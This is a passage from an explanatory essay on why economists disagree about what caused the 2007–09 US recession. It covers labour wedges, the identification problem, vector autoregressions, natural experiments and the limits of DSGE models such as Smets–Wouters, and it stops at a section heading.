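If people had become less willing to work, employers should have had trouble filling jobs. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, who found much of the argument persuasive, could not see why so many people then applied whenever a job was advertised, even at Walmart. Mulligan's partial answer is that young people look for work every summer, and in 2009 their hours rose about as much as in a normal year, which is odd if employers had no use for more workers. But summer also brings extra seasonal jobs, so employers' greater demand for workers could also explain the rise.

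The timing also fits poorly with the labour supply explanation. Congress made food stamps more generous in 2008 and again in 2009. It extended unemployment benefits in several steps, from a normal limit of 26 weeks to as many as 99 in some states. The 2009 stimulus law also paid 65 per cent of the cost of keeping an employer's health insurance after a layoff. By then employers were already cutting hundreds of thousands of jobs a month. Mulligan accepts in *The Redistribution Recession* that many of the changes were reasonable reactions to events. They are therefore more plausible as a reason hours stayed low than as the reason hours first fell. Investment also dropped about three quarters earlier than in his model.

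Mulligan's best evidence is that hours fell most among the people whose incentives changed most. Single people cut their hours more than married people, high earners cut theirs less, and the elderly, whose benefits had hardly changed, worked more. Hours also fell less in places where house prices held up, because fewer homeowners there could get their mortgages reduced by earning less.

But the household-debt account predicts the same regional pattern, and it better explains which jobs were lost. If people in a county become less willing to work, both its shops and its factories should lose workers. In Mian and Sufi's comparison, counties with high household debt had heavier job losses in shops but not in factories.

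Mulligan also estimates that raising the federal minimum wage from $5.15 an hour to $7.25 between 2007 and 2009 destroyed more than a million jobs. That would help explain the queues at Walmart, because a higher minimum wage makes employers want fewer workers without making people less willing to work. He acknowledges that slow-falling wages or difficulty matching workers with jobs could have many of the same effects as higher benefits.

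### Measuring wedges

Ohanian (2010), in *The Economic Crisis from a Neoclassical Perspective*, approached the recession without choosing a cause first. He started with a model of a frictionless economy, in which nothing prevents a trade that would benefit both sides. Three relationships hold in it:

- Output is what the available labour and capital can produce with current technology.
- People work until the least they would accept for another hour equals the value of what that hour would produce.
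- People save until the return on new investment just makes up for consuming later instead of now.

He then put actual data into each relationship. The two sides never match exactly, and economists call the percentage gap a wedge. A labour wedge of −10 per cent has the same effect as a 10 per cent tax on wages. The results come from a shorter account, Ohanian (2011), *Accounting for the Great Recession*:

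| Recession | Labour wedge | Investment wedge | Productivity wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2007–09 | −12.9% | 0.3% | −0.1% |
| United States, average of other post-war recessions | −2.4% | 1.8% | −2.2% |
| Six other rich countries, 2007–09 | 0.9% | 0.1% | −7.1% |

A rough calculation shows where the large American figure comes from. Per person, hours fell by 8.7 per cent and output by 7.2 per cent, so each hour of work produced about 1.6 per cent more than before. Consumption fell by 5.4 per cent. In the standard version of the model, people who consume less and have more free time will accept lower pay, in this case about 9 per cent lower. Employers should have been a little keener to hire and workers much keener to work, yet hours fell. The gap between output per hour and the pay workers would accept therefore grew by about 11 per cent, close to Ohanian's 12.9. When he put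 only the labour wedge into the model, output, employment and investment fell by roughly as much as they did in reality.

The labour wedge shows economists where to look for the recession's cause, but not what the cause was. Suppose an hour of someone's work would produce goods worth $20, and the person would do it for $17. In the frictionless economy, somebody hires them. If nobody does, the data show a labour wedge of −15 per cent, whatever the reason. The person may have turned the job down because taking it would cost $4 an hour in lost benefits, as Mulligan argues. The employer may have no customers for the goods and be unable to cut prices and wages, which fits both the household-debt and tight-money accounts. Or the employer may be unable to borrow enough to meet the payroll.

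Ohanian uses his results to argue against the panic account. In the usual models of financial crises, trouble in credit markets raises the cost of investing, which should produce a large investment wedge, and he found almost none. But Chodorow-Reich found that companies with weaker banks cut more jobs, and those losses would appear in the labour wedge. Lawrence Christiano and Joshua Davis argue that the investment wedge is large in models that include the cost of changing investment quickly, although other economists dispute this. Ohanian accepts that a theory linking financial distress to the labour wedge could still support the panic account, and concludes that the labour wedge "remains unexplained".

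The other countries give another reason not to infer a cause from a wedge. Germany's output per person fell by 7.2 per cent, the same as America's, but its employment did not fall, so its loss appears as low productivity. German workers need not have become worse at their jobs. If a factory loses a tenth of its orders, the accounts show a labour problem if it lays off a tenth of its staff, and a productivity problem if it keeps everyone on with less to do. Ohanian had no figures for hours outside the United States, so a shorter working week abroad also looked like a fall in productivity.

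### Shares that add up to more than the whole

Taken at face value, Hamilton's equation explains the entire downturn to the end of 2008, the benefits Mulligan studied explain at least half of the lost hours, and housing explains 65 per cent of the job losses on Mian and Sufi's estimate. These shares add up to more than 200 per cent. Output, hours and jobs are different quantities, but they fell together, and the total would still exceed 100 per cent if all three shares were measured in the same way. Ohanian's labour wedge also accounts for nearly all of the recession, but it should not be added to the total because it measures the effect of the causes, whatever they were.

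A total above 100 per cent does not by itself show that anyone is wrong, as with the housing bust and fragile funding in the earlier invented example. A car worker might lose his job because high petrol prices have put off some buyers and mortgage debt has put off others, when the factory could have survived either loss alone. He might then turn down a worse-paid job because his benefits have gone up. Without any one of the oil shock, the debt or the extra benefits, he would be working. It is therefore correct to attribute his unemployment fully to each of the three, which gives a total of 300 per cent.

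The shares add up to 100 per cent only if one adopts a rule for dividing the loss. In the invented example, 4 per cent of output was lost. If one introduces the housing bust first, it accounts for the 1 point it would have caused alone, and fragile funding accounts for the other 3. If one introduces fragile funding first, it accounts for nothing and housing accounts for all 4. Averaging the two orders gives housing 2.5 points and funding 1.5. But the average adds no information about the economy, and someone deciding whether to regulate funding would still want to know that doing so would have prevented 3 points of the loss.

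Some of the excess, though, is probably error. Hamilton's equation contains only oil prices and past growth, so its estimate of oil's effect can include damage that falling house prices did in the same months. Only benefits change in Mulligan's model, and he chose an elasticity that makes them account for the whole fall in hours. His measure of benefits also includes forgiven mortgage debt, much of which existed only because house prices had collapsed. If forgiveness discouraged some people from working, both his account and the household-debt account include those lost hours. If it did not, his estimate is too high, and the total would exceed 100 per cent either way.

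## Why statistical evidence does not settle the cause

More data often cannot show which of these estimates are wrong, because economies that work in quite different ways can produce exactly the same figures. Economists call this the identification problem. Identifying a cause means showing that the data support one causal explanation and exclude the others.

### Different economies with the same statistics

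Imagine an economy with only two quantities, spending (*y*) and credit (*c*), both measured as distances from their normal levels:

*y* = *a* × *c* + *u*

*c* = *b* × *y* + *v*

Here *a* is the amount by which an extra unit of credit raises spending. Spending can also raise credit, because people who spend more borrow more, and *b* is the amount by which an extra unit of spending does so. The shocks *u* and *v* are unrelated to each other. Economists can observe *y* and *c* but have to infer everything else.

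The table gives three versions of this economy. Variance measures how widely a quantity swings, and covariance measures how far two quantities move together.

| Economy | *a* | *b* | Variance of *u* | Variance of *v* | Variance of spending | Variance of credit | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit drives spending | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Each affects the other | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.25 | 0.56 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
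| Spending drives credit | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When credit drives spending, spending is credit plus a separate shock, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2. When spending drives credit, credit is half of spending plus a separate shock, so its variance is 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1. The three observable numbers are the same in every row, and they are too few to determine the four unknowns. If the shocks follow a bell curve, no other statistic would distinguish the economies, and a thousand years of data would only allow more exact estimates of the same three numbers.

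A forecaster can ignore the difference, because in every version spending is on average one unit above normal when credit is. But the difference matters if the government adds a unit of credit. Spending then rises by one unit if credit drives spending, and not at all if spending drives credit. John Cochrane's *Shocks* (1994) makes the same point about the weather: forecasts predict it, but "shooting the weatherman will not produce a sunny weekend". Bernanke's panic factors moved closely with output in 2008, but credit would do the same in any of these economies, whether or not it drove spending.

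Choosing between explanations that fit the data equally well requires information from outside the equations. Suppose a court ruling forces banks to lend one unit less, for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. If spending then falls by one unit, credit drives spending. Economists call such an event an instrument if it affects spending only through credit. Without an instrument, they have to assume part of the answer, for instance that *b* is zero.

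### Sims and the "incredible" assumptions

In the large statistical models of the 1960s and 1970s, economists chose between explanations that fit the data equally well mainly by leaving variables out of equations. In the textbook example, the weather affects how much of a crop farmers supply but not how much people want to buy, so it is left out of the demand equation. If that assumption is right, a bad harvest shows how buyers respond to a higher price.

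Christopher Sims, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on cause and effect in macroeconomics, thought most assumptions of this kind were not believable. In *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980), he gave the example of a frost in Brazil. American coffee drinkers who read about it may stock up before the price rises, so the weather affects demand as well as supply. He also counted over 90 variables that a Federal Reserve and MIT model treated as coming from outside the economy. Many were treated this way by default. Exports and farm prices were included because explaining them would have taken too much work, and government spending because it was a policy, although policy reacts to the economy.

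Sims called the resulting identification "incredible", though he thought the models forecast reasonably well. Sims (1982) added that their restrictions were mainly simplifications, chosen to avoid conflicting with the data. Such simplifications can improve a forecast, but they are not knowledge about the economy and cannot show what causes what.

His alternative was the vector autoregression, or VAR, a set of equations that predict each series from the recent past of all the series. A VAR of credit and spending would predict this quarter's value of each from earlier values of both. The economist does not have to decide beforehand which variables to leave out of which equation. Leamer (1985) took it for granted that VARs were useful for forecasting, but noted that their users also drew causal conclusions from them, such as how a different rule for the money supply would have affected output.

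To draw those conclusions, they have to interpret the surprises, the part of each quarter's figures that the past did not predict. If credit and spending are both unexpectedly low in the same quarter, either may have pulled down the other, which is the same problem as with the two equations above. Economists usually deal with it by putting the series in order and assuming that none reacts within the quarter to those placed after it. In the example, credit shocks explain half the variance of spending if credit is placed first, but none of it if spending is. Gertler and Gilchrist make this kind of assumption when they assume that banking distress takes a quarter to affect jobs.

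Other economists instead make assumptions about long-run effects, for example that a change in demand has no permanent effect on output. Faust and Leeper (1997) showed that this approach is unreliable too, unless the economy meets three kinds of strong condition.

### Shocks that nobody can name

At a conference session in 1993, prominent macroeconomists went through a long list of possible causes of the 1990 recession and, in Cochrane's words, "came up empty-handed". He then examined how much of the movement in US output each popular candidate could explain. His results for money depended heavily on which variables he included and how he ordered them. In a VAR of money, output and prices, using quarterly data from 1959 to 1992, shocks to money explained 82 per cent of the variation in output three years ahead. That share fell to 41 per cent when he added an interest rate and consumption,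 and to 14 per cent when he also put money last in the order.

Cochrane concluded that monetary policy shocks explained at most 20 per cent of the variation in output. Oil prices explained less than 10 per cent, because there were only a few large rises and most ups and downs in output did not follow one. Credit shocks also seemed unimportant after the war. His estimate for changes in technology was 70 per cent with a method that the economist Edward Prescott had used, but 0.002 per cent when he counted only the forecastable part of output growth.

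These figures are averages over several decades, so they don't identify the cause of a particular recession. A shock that happens once in fifty years explains little of the usual variation in output, but it can still cause the worst recession of the period. Cochrane's sample contained nothing like the panic of 2008, so his low figures for oil and credit are weak evidence against Hamilton's and Bernanke's accounts of that year.

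The largest share, between 50 and 70 per cent, went to surprises in consumption and output, which are part of what needs explaining. Cochrane suggested that people might be acting on news that economists do not see. A worker who hears that her factory will close cuts her spending straight away, even though she would have no idea how to forecast next year's GDP. When many people get bad news about their own prospects, total consumption falls before output does, although nobody could say what the news was. If this view is right, he wrote, "we will forever remain ignorant of the fundamental causes of economic fluctuations."

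Cochrane had trouble making the explanation based on news about the future work, and he did not claim that it was right. In a standard model, people who learn that technology will improve in a year feel richer, so they consume more and work less. Output falls until the improvement arrives, so good news causes a recession, which he called "a binge and a vacation". He came closer to matching the data when he combined news with immediate changes in technology. He left open the possibility that economists will never know what causes recessions, but he also thought that better theories might yet show one of the familiar shocks to be important.

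### Too much overlap in 2007–2009

Stock and Watson (2012), in *Disentangling the Channels of the 2007–09 Recession*, used far more data, summarising 200 quarterly series from 1959 to 2011 in six factors, much as Bernanke later did with his financial series. Factors fitted to data from before the recession tracked most of what happened during it, which suggested that the shocks were larger versions of earlier ones. Sims, who commented on the study, was only partly convinced, because in monthly data the usual relationships between the series had produced "large error after large error" at the height of the crisis.

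To find out what the shocks were, Stock and Watson used 18 instruments for six types of shock, most of them taken from other economists' work. Their instruments for uncertainty included the volatility of share prices and an index of how often newspapers mentioned uncertainty about economic policy. They estimated a separate shock from each instrument, which let them check the instruments against each other. Two good measures of the same shock should produce identical results, with a correlation of 1, and measures of different shocks should be uncorrelated.

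The measures did badly on both counts. Two estimates of the oil shock, one of them using Hamilton's measure, had a correlation of only 0.15. Estimates of uncertainty shocks had an average correlation of 0.73 with those of credit shocks, about as high as the correlations within each type. Most of the instruments were also weak, which makes the results imprecise. The table shows how much of the fall in GDP between the end of 2007 and mid-2009 each type of shock explains, depending on the instrument. The six factors capture a fall in GDP of 9.2 per cent relative to its trend.

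| Type of shock | Number of instruments | Fall in GDP explained, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and financial risk | 3 | 3.2 to 6.3 |
| Uncertainty | 2 | 4.1 to 5.8 |
| Monetary policy | 4 | 0.1 to 3.7 |
| Oil | 3 | 0.8 to 2.1 |
| Taxes and government spending | 3 | −0.3 to 1.6 |
| Productivity | 3 | −0.3 to 0.1 |

The rows cannot be summed because the shocks overlap. Stock and Watson's combined measure of credit and uncertainty explained 6.2 of the 9.2 points, about two-thirds. They thought that oil had contributed early on and that the main shocks were financial, but said the overlaps "preclude a compelling decomposition".

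This fits the panic account, but the list of shocks does not include house prices. If falling house prices frightened investors and weakened banks, the damage would show up under credit or uncertainty. The range for monetary policy is also wide enough to be consistent with either Sumner's view or that of his critics. Part of it arises because the model predicted interest rates below zero, so a rate stuck at zero counts as tight money.

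The economists who discussed the study were sceptical about naming shocks at all. Alan Blinder warned against treating an equation's errors as real events. He said a "consumption shock" partly reflects "our inadequate understanding of consumer spending". Sims found the attempt to name the factors "completely unconvincing", because most of the instruments came from models of the same data that Stock and Watson were trying to explain. Refet Gürkaynak added that financial prices reflect whatever investors know. A large financial shock may therefore mean that the model omits information that investors had. This is close to Cochrane's idea about news.

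### One main shock, or one way of spreading

In *Business Cycle Anatomy*, Angeletos, Collard and Dellas (2020) fitted a VAR to ten US series from 1955 to 2017, including unemployment, investment, productivity and inflation. Without naming the shocks in advance, they searched for the single combination of surprises that explained the most movement in unemployment over cycles of one and a half to eight years. They did the same for GDP, hours worked, investment and consumption.

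The searches for unemployment, GDP, hours and investment found almost the same shock, and the search for consumption found a similar one. Each of the first four shocks explained about three-quarters of the cyclical movement in the series it was chosen to explain, and more than half of the movement in the others. The close match between the shocks is more impressive than their size, because any search for the largest shock will find a large one, but the five searches could have found different shocks.

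Angeletos and colleagues call the shock that best explains unemployment the main business cycle shock. It has little connection with productivity, and they estimate that news about future productivity accounts for only about a tenth of the movement in unemployment. That counts against one version of Cochrane's idea, although people may be reacting to other news, such as coming layoffs. The same shock explains less than 10 per cent of the movement in inflation. In textbook models a fall in demand lowers inflation, so this result is hard to reconcile with the household-debt, panic and tight-money accounts unless prices respond very little to demand.

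Angeletos and colleagues acknowledge that the main shock may also be several different shocks that affect the economy in the same way. Cochrane had argued that recessions look so alike that they probably have a common source, since different shocks should leave different traces. But the similarity could come from how shocks spread through the economy. In *Beyond Shocks*, an overview of a 1998 conference at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Fuhrer and Schuh report that the economist Rudiger Dornbusch compared economic collapses to the collapse of a badly constructed building in an earthquake. Any strong enough earthquake would have brought the building down, and the rubble would look much the same each time. If a housing bust and a bank run both lead firms to lay people off and households to stop buying cars, national figures for jobs and spending may not show which came first.

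### Only twelve recessions

Comparing many recessions would help, but NBER lists only twelve in the United States between 1948 and 2020, and had added no more by August 2026. If six possible causes can each be present or absent, there are 64 combinations, and twelve recessions cannot cover them. Possible causes also tend to occur together. By the early 1990s an oil price rise had preceded every post-war recession, as Hamilton had stressed, but Cochrane pointed out that large shocks to money, interest rates and technology also appeared around the start of each one.

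Vector autoregressions (VARs) get around the small number of recessions by using data from every quarter, in expansions as well as recessions, which gives them a few hundred observations. This works only if a shock's effects are proportional to its size. Olivier Blanchard doubted this when he discussed Stock and Watson's study. He said that the harm a 1-point fall in growth does to bank loans depends on whether the economy was growing at 4 per cent or at 1 per cent. Bank runs may be a more extreme case if, as in Gertler and Kiyotaki's model, they become possible only past a threshold.

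Economists who study recessions one at a time do not agree either. At the Boston conference, Peter Temin blamed cuts in government spending for the recessions of 1957 and 1969, and higher oil prices for the recession of 1973. Christina Romer argued that the Federal Reserve had deliberately tightened policy to bring down inflation before the 1957 and 1969 recessions, and that it shared the blame with oil prices for the 1973 one. They disagree partly about the facts of the 1957 recession, since Romer noted that the federal budget was giving the economy more support in the late 1950s, not less.

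Temin and Romer also disagree about what counts as a cause of the 1973 recession. Temin does not count a central bank's normal response to events, so if oil prices rise and the bank fights the inflation that follows, the cause is the rise in oil prices. Romer counts the response if officials made a conscious choice, or if people were discussing alternatives at the time. In 1974 the economy was already shrinking and many were calling for lower interest rates, so by her rule the Federal Reserve was partly responsible. More data would not settle this part of the dispute. It resembles the argument over Sumner's bus driver, except that here the central bank acted.

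### What natural experiments can show

Nakamura and Steinsson (2018) are more hopeful in *Identification in Macroeconomics*, though they accept that national data can be badly misleading. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply in 2008 because the economy was weakening, so a simple comparison of interest rates and output would make rate cuts appear to cause recessions. The Federal Reserve also employs hundreds of economists to fit its decisions to the state of the economy as closely as possible, so very few of those decisions resemble an experiment. But economists can look for changes that happened for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy and use them to measure one effect at a time.

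In one such case, the US government sent out stimulus payments, and the timing of each household's cheque was random. Researchers compared households that had received the money with those still waiting, and found that people spent about 25 cents of each dollar on non-durable goods within three months. In simple models where people can borrow and save freely, they spread a one-off payment over the rest of their lives and spend almost none of it at once. The result is therefore evidence against those models and for ones in which many households are short of cash or cannot easily borrow. The household-debt account also relies on households like these.

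In the two-equation economy, one good experiment would be enough to work out how much of any slump was caused by a loss of credit. Suppose it showed that *a* is 1. The data would then imply that *b* is 0. If spending is 3 units below normal and credit is 2 units below, the loss of credit explains 2 units of the lost spending and something else explains the remaining unit. If *a* were 0 instead, credit would explain none of the lost spending.

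Real experiments are less conclusive because the effect they measure in one setting may be different in another. Nakamura and Steinsson point out that the effect of a change in interest rates depends on how long people expect it to last, whether they saw it coming, what happens to taxes, and how many people are out of work. Chodorow-Reich's comparison of firms has the same limitation, since his result for small and medium-sized companies did not hold for the largest.

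Christina and David Romer drew on another source of evidence, the Federal Reserve's written records. They worked out the interest rate that officials intended to set, then removed the part that the bank's own forecasts could explain. What is left should be closer to a policy change made for other reasons. In an appendix, Nakamura and Steinsson report that the largest effects of these changes on industrial production and unemployment are about six times those in a standard VAR. On these estimates, monetary policy is a major source of fluctuations, so Cochrane's limit of 20 per cent may be much too low. But the gap also shows that two respectable ways of isolating the same kind of shock can give very different answers.

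In *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Causal Effects in Macroeconomics*, Stock and Watson (2018) welcome the growing use of outside events as instruments and set out the conditions under which the results are valid. Their own study of the recession had problems with this approach because most of its instruments were weak.

Nakamura and Steinsson are more hopeful about combining experiments with models. As the household-debt studies found, comparisons between regions do not directly give national effects, but a model that cannot reproduce the regional results is probably wrong about the nation too. Jones, Midrigan and Philippon combined state and national data in a similar way, but their estimate of the jobs lost to tighter credit still depended heavily on what they assumed about the central bank.

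## What economic models can and cannot explain

Economists often use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models to work out how a recession would have gone without a particular shock. In these models, households and firms plan ahead (dynamic), random shocks hit them (stochastic), and the markets for goods, labour and credit affect one another (general equilibrium). An economist can remove one shock, rerun the simulation and see how much of the recession disappears.

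### How economists build a DSGE model

The standard example is a model of the US economy that Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published in 2007. *New Keynesian Models* (Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan, 2008) reports that the European Central Bank was using a version of it within a year. Households in the model choose how much to consume, save and work to be as well off as possible over time. Firms hire workers, invest and set prices, but cannot change every price whenever they like. The central bank follows a version of the Taylor rule.

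Each decision becomes an equation. A simplified one for consumption looks like this, with everything measured from its normal level:

*consumption now* = *expected consumption next quarter* − *s* × (*interest rate* − *expected inflation*) + *shock*

If *s* is 0.5 and the interest rate after inflation is 2 points above normal, households consume 1 per cent less now than they expect to consume next quarter. The shock is any change in consumption that the rest of the equation doesn't explain. The full model has seven shocks: to productivity, investment, government and foreign spending, the central bank's interest rate, the extra return on risky assets, price mark-ups, and wage mark-ups.

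The economist then needs values for parameters such as *s*. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (McDonald and Shalizi, 2022) counts 59 of them in the Smets–Wouters model. Five are fixed in advance and 18 follow from the others, which leaves 36 to estimate from seven data series. The economist starts with a prior for each of the 36, which is a best guess and a range around it. A computer calculates how probable the actual data would be if the best guesses were right, then searches for values that make the data more probable without moving too far from the priors.

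### Why the contributions always add up

Once economists have set the model's parameters, they can use it to divide each quarter's fall in output among the shocks. They often show the results as a bar chart whose coloured pieces add up exactly to the fall. The pieces would add up even if the model were badly wrong, so the exact match is not strong evidence for the model.

A model with two equations is enough to show why:

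*output* = *e* × *interest rate* + *demand shock*

*interest rate* = 0.5 × *output* + *policy shock*

Suppose output is 4 per cent below normal and the interest rate is 1 point below normal. The second equation says that the central bank should have cut by 2 points, so the policy shock is +1, meaning that money was too tight. If *e* is −1, the 1-point cut added 1 per cent to output, so the demand shock must have been −5. To find how much each shock contributed, the economist runs the model with one of them at a time. The table does this for three values of *e*:

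| Value of *e* | Policy shock | Demand shock | Output lost to policy | Output lost to demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −5 | 0.7% | 3.3% | 4% |
| −3 | 1 | −7 | 1.2% | 2.8% | 4% |
| +1 | 1 | −3 | 2% gained | 6% | 4% |

In the last row, higher interest rates make the economy grow, which hardly any economist believes. The pieces still add up to 4 per cent, because the demand shock is defined as whatever the rest of the equation does not explain. The pieces also add up in any linear model with as many shocks as data series, including the Smets–Wouters model, although in that model the sum also includes the effects of earlier shocks.

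A better test of a model is whether its shocks are random and unrelated to one another, as economists usually assume. If two shocks always move together, or one has to be implausibly large to fit the data, the equations are probably missing something.

### A model of the recession

Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt (2015), in *Understanding the Great Recession*, took more care than this over where their shocks came from. They estimated their model's parameters on data from before 2008, so the recession could not influence them. They then extended the economy's earlier trends beyond the middle of 2008 and asked whether four shocks could explain how far it fell below them:

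- a "financial wedge", the extra return that investors demand for funding companies, which they measured from the gap between corporate and government bond yields
- a "consumption wedge", a stronger wish to hold safe assets, which they worked out from interest rates and inflation forecasts
- a slowdown in productivity
- changes in government spending

With these shocks, the model reproduced the paths of eleven economic series quite well, including output, investment, unemployment and job vacancies. It also offers an explanation for why inflation fell by only 1 to 1.5 percentage points in such a deep slump. In the model, lower productivity and more expensive credit raised firms' costs, which partly offset the downward pressure on prices from weak demand.

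The financial wedge contributed most to the downturn. If both wedges had disappeared at the start of 2010, unemployment in the model would have been 5.5 per cent by early 2012, far below the actual rate. The limit on interest rate cuts had only a modest effect on output, although the explanation based on household debt depends on this limit.

Christiano and colleagues removed one shock at a time from the model and reported how much better the economy would have done without it. Because the model's equations are nonlinear, these separate contributions need not add up to the shocks' combined effect.

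The model's good fit is less impressive than it looks, because the modelers adjusted several of the shocks after seeing what happened. When they used the average measured path of the financial wedge, the model's economy began to recover around mid-2011, unlike the real one, so they chose a different path within the range that a second measure of bond yields allowed. The measured consumption wedge rose in 2011, which would have produced a slump that did not occur, so they held it constant from the end of 2010. They applied only a third of the financial wedge to firms' short-term borrowing, since the full amount produced too much inflation. They also chose the size of the productivity shock to match inflation and productivity. They disclose these choices and call most of them an "informal estimate" of the shock. Still, the financial wedge reflects an actual sharp rise in bond yields in 2008,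 whereas the demand shock in the two-equation example was just whatever the equations left unexplained.

The result fits the panic account, but the model could not have given much support to the household-debt account. Its households are all identical, so none owe money to others. If indebted families cut their spending, the effect could appear in the model only as part of something else, most likely the consumption wedge. The simulation starts from a healthy economy in the third quarter of 2008, so it covers most of the fall in output but leaves out the housing bust and the start of the recession. It also does not explain why bond yields rose. Christiano and colleagues say the rise could reflect higher costs of lending or investors' reluctance to hold corporate bonds, and their analysis does not depend on which is right.

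### The same slump under other names

In *Investment Shocks and the Relative Price of Investment*, Justiniano, Primiceri and Tambalotti estimated a model that includes shocks to how efficiently the economy turns investment goods into productive capital. If a company buys $100 of machinery and ends up with only $90 worth of useful equipment, this efficiency has fallen by 10 per cent. They found that these shocks drove most of the ups and downs in the US economy since the Second World War and were particularly important in 2008.

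The difference comes from which shocks each model includes. In Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt's model, a given amount of new investment always produces the same amount of capital. The technology for making investment goods can vary, but they assumed for simplicity that it stayed on its normal path after 2008. A collapse in investment therefore had to come from one of their four shocks, and the financial wedge was the obvious candidate.

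Justiniano and colleagues say the investment shock probably stands in for trouble in the financial sector, because it moves closely with the gaps between interest rates. They don't think machinery suddenly became less useful in the autumn of 2008, which would be hard to believe. The two models' accounts of what happened are therefore more similar than the names suggest. But someone who saw only the label "investment" would look for the problem in factories instead of in banks, where it was.

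*Risk Shocks* (Christiano, Motto and Rostagno, 2014) uses a third name, "risk", meaning how widely fortunes differ among individual businesses. When risk rises, lenders find it harder to tell who will repay, so they charge higher interest and companies invest less. The table, from slides by Christiano, shows how much of the variation in GDP over the business cycle each shock explains in this model and in a comparison model without the risk shock.

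| Shock | Model without risk | Model with risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | – | 62% |
| Efficiency of investment | 39% | 13% |
| Mark-ups | 31% | 12% |
| Technology | 18% | 2% |
| Government and other outside spending | 5% | 3% |
| Monetary policy | 4% | 2% |
| Consumer demand | 3% | 4% |

Adding one shock cut the share attributed to investment efficiency by two-thirds and nearly eliminated the share attributed to technology. The behavior of share prices supports at least part of this change. When investment becomes less efficient, capital becomes scarcer and its price should rise, whereas when risk increases, companies want less capital and its price should fall. Share prices are a rough measure of the price of capital, and they usually fall in recessions and rise in investment booms, as in the 1990s. Christiano reports that investment efficiency explains that boom well when the model leaves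 out the stock market, but that financial shocks become the main explanation when the model includes it. More data can therefore help economists distinguish between two shocks, provided the shocks have different measurable effects.

The 62 per cent figure is far from certain. In *Risk news shocks and the business cycle*, Pinter, Theodoridis and Yates estimated shocks to risk with a vector autoregression, which requires fewer assumptions about how people behave. They found that changes in risk and news about future risk together explained only about 20 per cent of economic fluctuations.

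The economist Noah Smith doubts that macroeconomic models explain much. In Noahpinion's *Macro always fights the last war* (2013), he points out that when macroeconomists say a model "explains" an event, they usually mean only that the event could happen in the model. He expected economists to produce plausible stories about 2008 from several conflicting models, and they had already begun to do so when he wrote.

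### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas of the University of Chicago argued that a relationship found in past data may break down when the government tries to use it. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes their behaviour. Economists adopted DSGE models in response to this problem, which had little to do with dividing recessions up by cause.

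Suppose firms hire more workers when inflation turns out higher than people expected:

*unemployment* = 5 − 0.5 × (*inflation* − *expected inflation*)

Suppose that, as long as everyone expects inflation of 2 per cent, the unemployment rate equals 6 per cent minus half the inflation rate. If the central bank raises inflation from 2 to 4 per cent, unemployment falls from 5 to 4 per cent, but it returns to 5 per cent once people expect the higher inflation. An economist using only data from before the change would find a perfect fit and could wrongly predict that the fall would last. In the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together, which seemed to support Lucas's argument that relationships found in past data can change when policy does.

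A model escapes this problem if its parameters stay the same when policy changes. DSGE models are meant to achieve this by starting from people's tastes and the available technology, which should not depend on what the central bank does. In the example, the economist would need to model how people form expectations and to estimate the first equation rather than the relationship that happens to appear in the data.

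Chari and colleagues argue that the Smets–Wouters model does not fully escape Lucas's critique. The model reproduces the tendency of US inflation to persist by assuming that firms automatically raise prices in line with past inflation whenever they do not set a new price. Data on individual prices show that firms do not behave this way. Timothy Cogley and Argia Sbordone found that the assumption is unnecessary if the central bank's policy drifts slowly over time. In that case, inflation persists because of policy and might stop persisting under a different policy, which is the problem Lucas warned about. The assumption matters for policy advice because the model implies that the cost of bringing inflation down quickly is enormous with it and tiny without it.

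McDonald and Shalizi also tested whether the model's estimated parameters for the central bank moved together with those for households and firms. They repeatedly generated artificial data from the model and estimated its parameters again each time. A few did move together, with correlations of up to 0.43, and they leave open whether the critique applies to the model. This is weak evidence that it does, because the true parameters never changed in these simulations. The correlations show that it is hard to estimate the central bank's behaviour separately from everyone else's using such data, which doesn't imply that households or firms would act differently under a new policy.

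### Shocks with no clear meaning

The Lucas critique also applies to shocks. Chari and colleagues say a shock is useful for judging policy only if the policy would not change it and economists know what it represents. They find that four of the seven shocks in the Smets–Wouters model fail this test.

The shock to wage mark-ups, which measure how far wages exceed the least workers would accept, is the worst of these shocks. Smets and Wouters attribute it to changes in how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with another. For that to be true, the mark-up would have to average 50 per cent with a standard deviation of more than 2,500 per cent, which Chari and colleagues call "absurd". They show that the shock is the same as the labour wedge that Ohanian measured.

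A fall in employment could mean that unions have become more powerful or that people have started to value their free time more. The data would look the same in either case, but the government should try to reverse the fall if unions are keeping wages too high and not if people simply want to work less.

The other three shocks have similar problems. The "government spending" shock varies 3.5 times as much as actual government spending, because it also includes items such as net exports, which respond to interest rates. The shock to the extra return on risky assets has six times the variance of short-term interest rates. The objection to the wage shock also applies to the shock to price mark-ups. Chari and colleagues concluded that the model was not yet fit for policy advice. They were criticising this model and others like it, but they use DSGE models themselves.

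In *The Trouble With Macroeconomics* (2016), Paul Romer, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on economic growth, attacked the way economists estimate these models. He recalls that Lucas and Thomas Sargent dismissed the large Keynesian models of the 1970s because the models' identifying assumptions were not credible. He writes that today's assumptions are "no more credible and far more opaque" (quoted in Niepelt's blog post of the same name as the paper). He blames strong priors, among other things.

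A prior can hide the fact that the data are uninformative. Suppose an economist guesses that a parameter is about 0.5, and the data would be equally probable at any value from 0 to 1. The estimate will be 0.5, which looks like a finding but is only the original guess. McDonald and Shalizi report that the data contain almost no information about the parameter in the Smets–Wouters model that measures how far wages follow past inflation. The prior was 0.5. Smets and Wouters estimated 0.59, and McDonald and Shalizi got 0.34 from data covering a different period.

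### Swapping the labels

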